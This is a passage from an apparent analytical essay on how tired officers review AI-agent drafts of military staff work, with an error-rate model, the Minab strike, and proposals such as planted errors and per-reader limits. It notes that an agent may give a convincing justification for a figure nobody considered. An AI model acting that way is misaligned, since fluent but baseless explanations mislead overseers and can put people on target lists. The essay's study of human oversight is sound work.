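凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese report on the American coverage, states that US analysts noticed the site's new use in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir, which supplies Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. If both statements are accurate, some staff were relying on a check that Palantir did not think it was providing.

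### Why AI drafts are hard for a tired reader

A person drafting an annex without AI can write only so many pages in a night, which limits how much a colleague has to read. An AI agent removes that limit, so the amount the headquarters can safely issue depends on how fast the colleague can read. The clearest effect of sleep loss on self-paced work is that people slow down.

AI-written drafts also give a tired reader fewer clues about where to check hardest. A human author who was unsure or in a hurry often leaves signs of it, such as an unfinished sentence, a half-empty column, or figures from a section known for careless work. An agent writes equally fluent prose whether its facts are right or wrong. Kane and Chaudhry warn that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates may lead operators to defer too much.

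In an interview with Democracy Now!, the researcher Heidy Khlaaf described a language model that misread an Arabic word for "payment" as "payload," which put people who had discussed a payment on a target list. Someone caught that error, but a translated sentence about a payload reads as smoothly as one about a payment, so nothing in it would prompt a reader to check the Arabic. This kind of error fits its context, like the theme words in the false-memory experiment.

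The reader of an AI-written entry also has no colleague to question. If a person had written it, an officer who doubted the one-hour water convoy could ask where the time came from, and might learn from the answer, or from a hesitation, that it was last week's figure. An AI agent can answer too, but it may give a convincing justification for a time that nobody ever considered. Tired people seem easier to talk out of their doubts, so a fluent reply could do more harm than no reply. A link to the source report would be more useful than an explanation.

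Drafting a document is also a way of checking it. An officer who plans a convoy by hand has to look at the road, and might notice the mountain before writing down an arrival time. That officer also learns about the situation while working, which helps in judging the next document. Someone who only approves an agent's drafts may know less about the battle by 0400, and so be less able to judge whether a claim is right. Canter similarly fears that too much automation would weaken officers' critical thinking and break the chain of human accountability.

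### A shift with 120 items

A calculation shows when these problems become serious. Suppose agents send one officer 120 items during a 12-hour shift. Each item is a short staff product, such as a supply request or an entry for a target list, and six of them (5%) contain a serious error. A rested officer needs four minutes per item and could therefore read 180 in the shift. That officer catches 80% of the errors.

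If *N* is the number of items, *R* the number read, *e* the share with a serious error and *k* the share of errors caught in the items read, then

- errors passed = e(N − kR)

The formula assumes that the officer approves the unread items along with the rest. The rested officer reads all 120 items and lets through 0.05 × (120 − 96), or 1.2 errors on average.

The Canadian command-post experiment suggests that an officer retains about 70% of normal capacity after one night without sleep and 40% after two. The other figures are assumptions.

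| Capacity | Read, of 120 | Errors passed, of 6 | Read, of 240 | Errors passed, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 120 | 1.2 | 180 | 4.8 |
| 70% | 120 | 1.2 | 126 | 7.0 |
| 40% | 72 | 3.1 | 72 | 9.1 |

After the first lost night, the officer can still read 126 items in a shift, enough to cover all 120, but reading the 120 takes 11.4 hours instead of eight. That leaves about half an hour to sort out the five or so errors the officer finds and any correct items flagged by mistake. A headquarters that counted only finished items would not notice a problem until the reading no longer fitted into the shift.

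On the second night, the officer leaves 48 items unread, and these contain most of the errors that get through. Doubling the output to 240 items roughly triples the errors that get past an officer at 40% capacity, from 3.1 to 9.1. It quadruples the errors that get past a rested officer, who can no longer read everything either.

The 40% figure applies to about 0500 on the second night, so an officer whose shift began the previous evening would have read faster during the first few hours.

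### If tired readers also catch less

The calculation's most optimistic assumption is probably that a tired officer has the same 80% catch rate as a rested one. If sleep loss instead reduces the rate to 60%, the officer at 70% capacity still reads all 120 items but lets through 2.4 errors, twice as many as before. At 40% capacity, the number rises from 3.1 to 3.8.

The first lost night therefore looks safe only if tiredness slows the work without reducing the officer's accuracy. That may be nearly true for catching swapped digits, but no experiment has tested it for catching claims like the impossible convoy.

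An officer on the second night could also hurry through all 120 items, spending six minutes on each instead of the ten that the lower capacity calls for. This would pass fewer errors than reading 72 items properly if the officer still caught more than 48% of them at that speed. An officer who expects to miss more than half would do better to read fewer items and report the rest as unread.

The 5% error rate is also a guess. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. But the benchmark dates from 2025 and tests what a model can recall, so it is a poor guide to how often a current agent makes errors when copying figures from a database. The number of errors the officer passes is proportional to the error rate, so if agents made serious errors in only 1% of items, the officer at 40% capacity would pass about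 0.6 instead of 3.1.

### Compared with a tired staff drafting by hand

Without agents, tired people write a headquarters' orders at 0400, and they also make mistakes. In the example, the officer at 40% capacity misses 3.1 errors in 120 items, so 2.6% of the finished items are wrong. By this measure, agents are the better choice if more than 2.6% of items drafted by hand would still be wrong after whatever checking the staff can manage.

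If the staff could write all 120 items by hand and the same tired officer checked them, the officer would read 72 of them, the same number as with AI drafts. The better method would then be the one that put fewer errors into the drafts. Hand drafting would be worse if the writers made serious errors in more than 5% of items.

A tired staff would probably write fewer items, however. If it produced only 72, the officer could read them all. Even if 13% of the drafts had serious errors, only 2.6% of the finished items would. But 48 items would not get written, and some unit might be waiting for one of them. Whether going without an item is worse than receiving one the officer hasn't read depends on the item. A late request for spare parts causes some delay, while a wrong entry on a target list can kill people.

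In the artillery study, 36% of one tired chart operator's plots were inaccurate by the end, so error rates above 13% are possible. But many of those inaccuracies would not count as serious, so the study doesn't show how often a tired logistics officer would make a serious error with a convoy.

The comparison also depends on what happens to the people who no longer have to write. Suppose a rested officer takes 30 minutes to draft an item by hand. At 40% capacity, the same draft would take 75 minutes, and 120 items would occupy 13 people for the whole shift. Reading 120 agent drafts at that capacity takes 20 hours, which two officers can split. If the headquarters keeps all 13 people, two can read every item while the others sleep, and 1.2 errors get through. If it keeps only one reader, 3.1 errors get through. CSET's example of 20 people doing the work of 2,000 shows why a headquarters may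 be tempted to use the whole gain to cut staff and keep no extra people for checking.

Agents' errors may also share a cause more often than people's do. Thirteen writers will probably make different mistakes, but an agent that draws on one outdated table can repeat the same mistake in every item that uses it. If all six errors in the example had a single cause, a reader might recognize it and fix all six, or accept it and pass all six. A rested officer could still miss an average of 1.2 errors, but would miss all six on a bad night.

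### Software for sums and sources

Software can recompute a brigade's water requirement and check 180 deliveries against the database in moments, at any hour. This should remove most swapped digits and missing escorts before a person sees the draft. Suppose half of the six errors are of this kind and the software catches them all. An officer at 40% capacity would then pass about 1.6 errors instead of 3.1. If the remaining errors are harder and the officer catches only half of those in the items read, 2.1 errors would get through, which is still a clear improvement.

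A program can do some plausibility checks as arithmetic once somebody has thought of the rule. For example, it could divide distance by time, find that a convoy would have to average 120 kilometers an hour, and flag the plan because that exceeds a set speed for loaded trucks. The staff should write such rules when rested, because thinking of what to check seems to be the part that sleep loss harms. Even then, they cannot write a rule for every impossible claim.

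Source matching also needs sources that the software can reach. CSET found that much of the necessary data exists only in individual units, often on slides or in spreadsheets with their own formats. The Minab reports describe a more dangerous gap, in which a correction existed but was missing from the main database. A program comparing a target list with that database would have found no discrepancy. Showing the date of the newest source beside each claim would at least let readers see which facts were old. The Berlin experiment suggests that links to the sources would also help.

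A bipartisan House bill would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not rely on AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This would help only if the second source had a different origin from the AI's data, because an old map made without AI can contain the same error as an old database.

A second language model could check the drafts for claims that cannot be true, and it would work as fast at 0400 as at noon. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that militaries cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed and should use the same technology to strengthen oversight. But two models trained on similar text and given the same database may miss the same errors, as two tired officers may, so the headquarters would have to measure how many additional errors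 the second model catches.

A staff should record which checks its software performs and which it does not, so that officers can focus their limited attention on the checks the software doesn't perform.

### Planted errors

A staff could measure its catch rate by adding items with known errors to the work under review and counting how many the readers flag. A search found no published trial of this in a headquarters, so the case for it rests on argument. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) points out that standard tests of AI models reveal little about how people use them under stress and time pressure. Planted errors would test the reader and the software together, during their normal working hours.

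Planted errors would also give readers prompt feedback, which document review lacks and which may have helped the chatbot users reject wrong answers. An officer who learns at 0200 that they missed three of the last five planted errors has a reason to slow down or ask for relief.

A single night includes too few planted errors to measure a reader's catch rate precisely. If a reader catches eight of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 94%. After a week, with 56 of 70 caught, the range narrows to about 69% to 88%. Because the readers on a night shift together check more planted errors than any one officer does, the method can show that the shift is missing too many sooner than it can show that one officer is.

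Several details would decide whether the result meant anything:

- The planted items should include impossible convoys as well as swapped digits, and some claims that are surprising but true.
- Readers should not know how many to expect. Ten planted errors among 130 items would raise the share with errors from 5% to about 12%, which may make people readier to flag than they are on an ordinary night.
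- The staff should repeat the measurement when the model changes. The Pentagon's strategy calls for adopting leading models within 30 days of their release, and a new model may make different mistakes.

The greatest danger is that a planted error ends up in a real order. For target lists especially, the planted items should go into a separate copy that cannot reach the weapons, even though readers may then realize it is an exercise.

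Reviews after an operation could add evidence from real mistakes. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) recommends reports on where AI's choices worked and where they failed. Such reports can include only the errors that somebody eventually found, so planted errors would still be needed.

### A limit on items per reader

In the example, an officer at 40% capacity can properly read 72 items, so a limit of 72 would prevent the other 48 from going out signed but not properly read. For 240 items, the headquarters would need four readers at that capacity. With only one, it would have to hold the other 168 items, drop them or send them out marked as unchecked.

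A limit shows the commander the shortage but does not reduce it. A commander who sees 48 unread items at 0300 can wake someone whose shift is about to start, postpone part of the order or knowingly accept the risk. The commander can also have the officer read the most dangerous items first, so that those left unread are mostly routine requests.

The limit would have to depend on how recently the reader had slept. A limit of 120 items suits an officer who has missed one night of sleep but overloads one who has missed two. Asking readers when they last slept would give a rough basis for setting the limit, and planted errors could show whether it was low enough. A limit also doesn't stop an officer from signing all 72 items in an hour, so the software should record how long each item was open and which sources the reader consulted.

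The main objection to a limit is that it gives up the speed the military bought the software for. Stanley presents 13,000 targets and shorter timelines as proof that AI-enabled warfare works. A headquarters facing an enemy that moves just as fast may have good reasons to issue an order that nobody has fully read. But the number of rested readers still limits how much it can safely produce, and adding more AI agents will not raise that limit.

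### Decisions outside the circadian low

Agents can draft at any hour, so a headquarters has some choice about when people read the drafts. Suppose agents finish the 120 items by 1400 instead of midnight, and the officer reads them during the afternoon and evening. At 0400, software compares the latest version with the approved one and flags 15 changed items. Even at ten minutes each, reading those takes two and a half hours, compared with 20 hours for all 120.

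The staff would have to trust the comparison to find every change that matters. A convoy can become impossible when road conditions change, even if its entry stays the same, so the software should also list entries that depend on any fact that has changed. Approving early also means working from older information, which may matter little for supply requests but may rule the method out for moving targets.

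Some decisions require judgement as well as error checking. Summers describes British targeting practice, in which a legal adviser assesses whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser assesses whether it would be wise. A lawful strike might still divide a coalition or turn a local population against the force. Checking calculations and sources cannot settle whether a strike is wise. When enemy action permits, a headquarters has good reason to reserve such decisions for someone who has slept, since naps and caffeine restore alertness more reliably than judgement.

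The time available to check staff work is shrinking. For decades, air planners have used a 72-hour cycle to plan each day's sorties, which lets them put off a doubtful decision until morning. CSET suggests that AI offers a chance to revisit that timeline. If planners cut it to a few hours, someone will have to approve a plan before dawn whenever a cycle begins after midnight.
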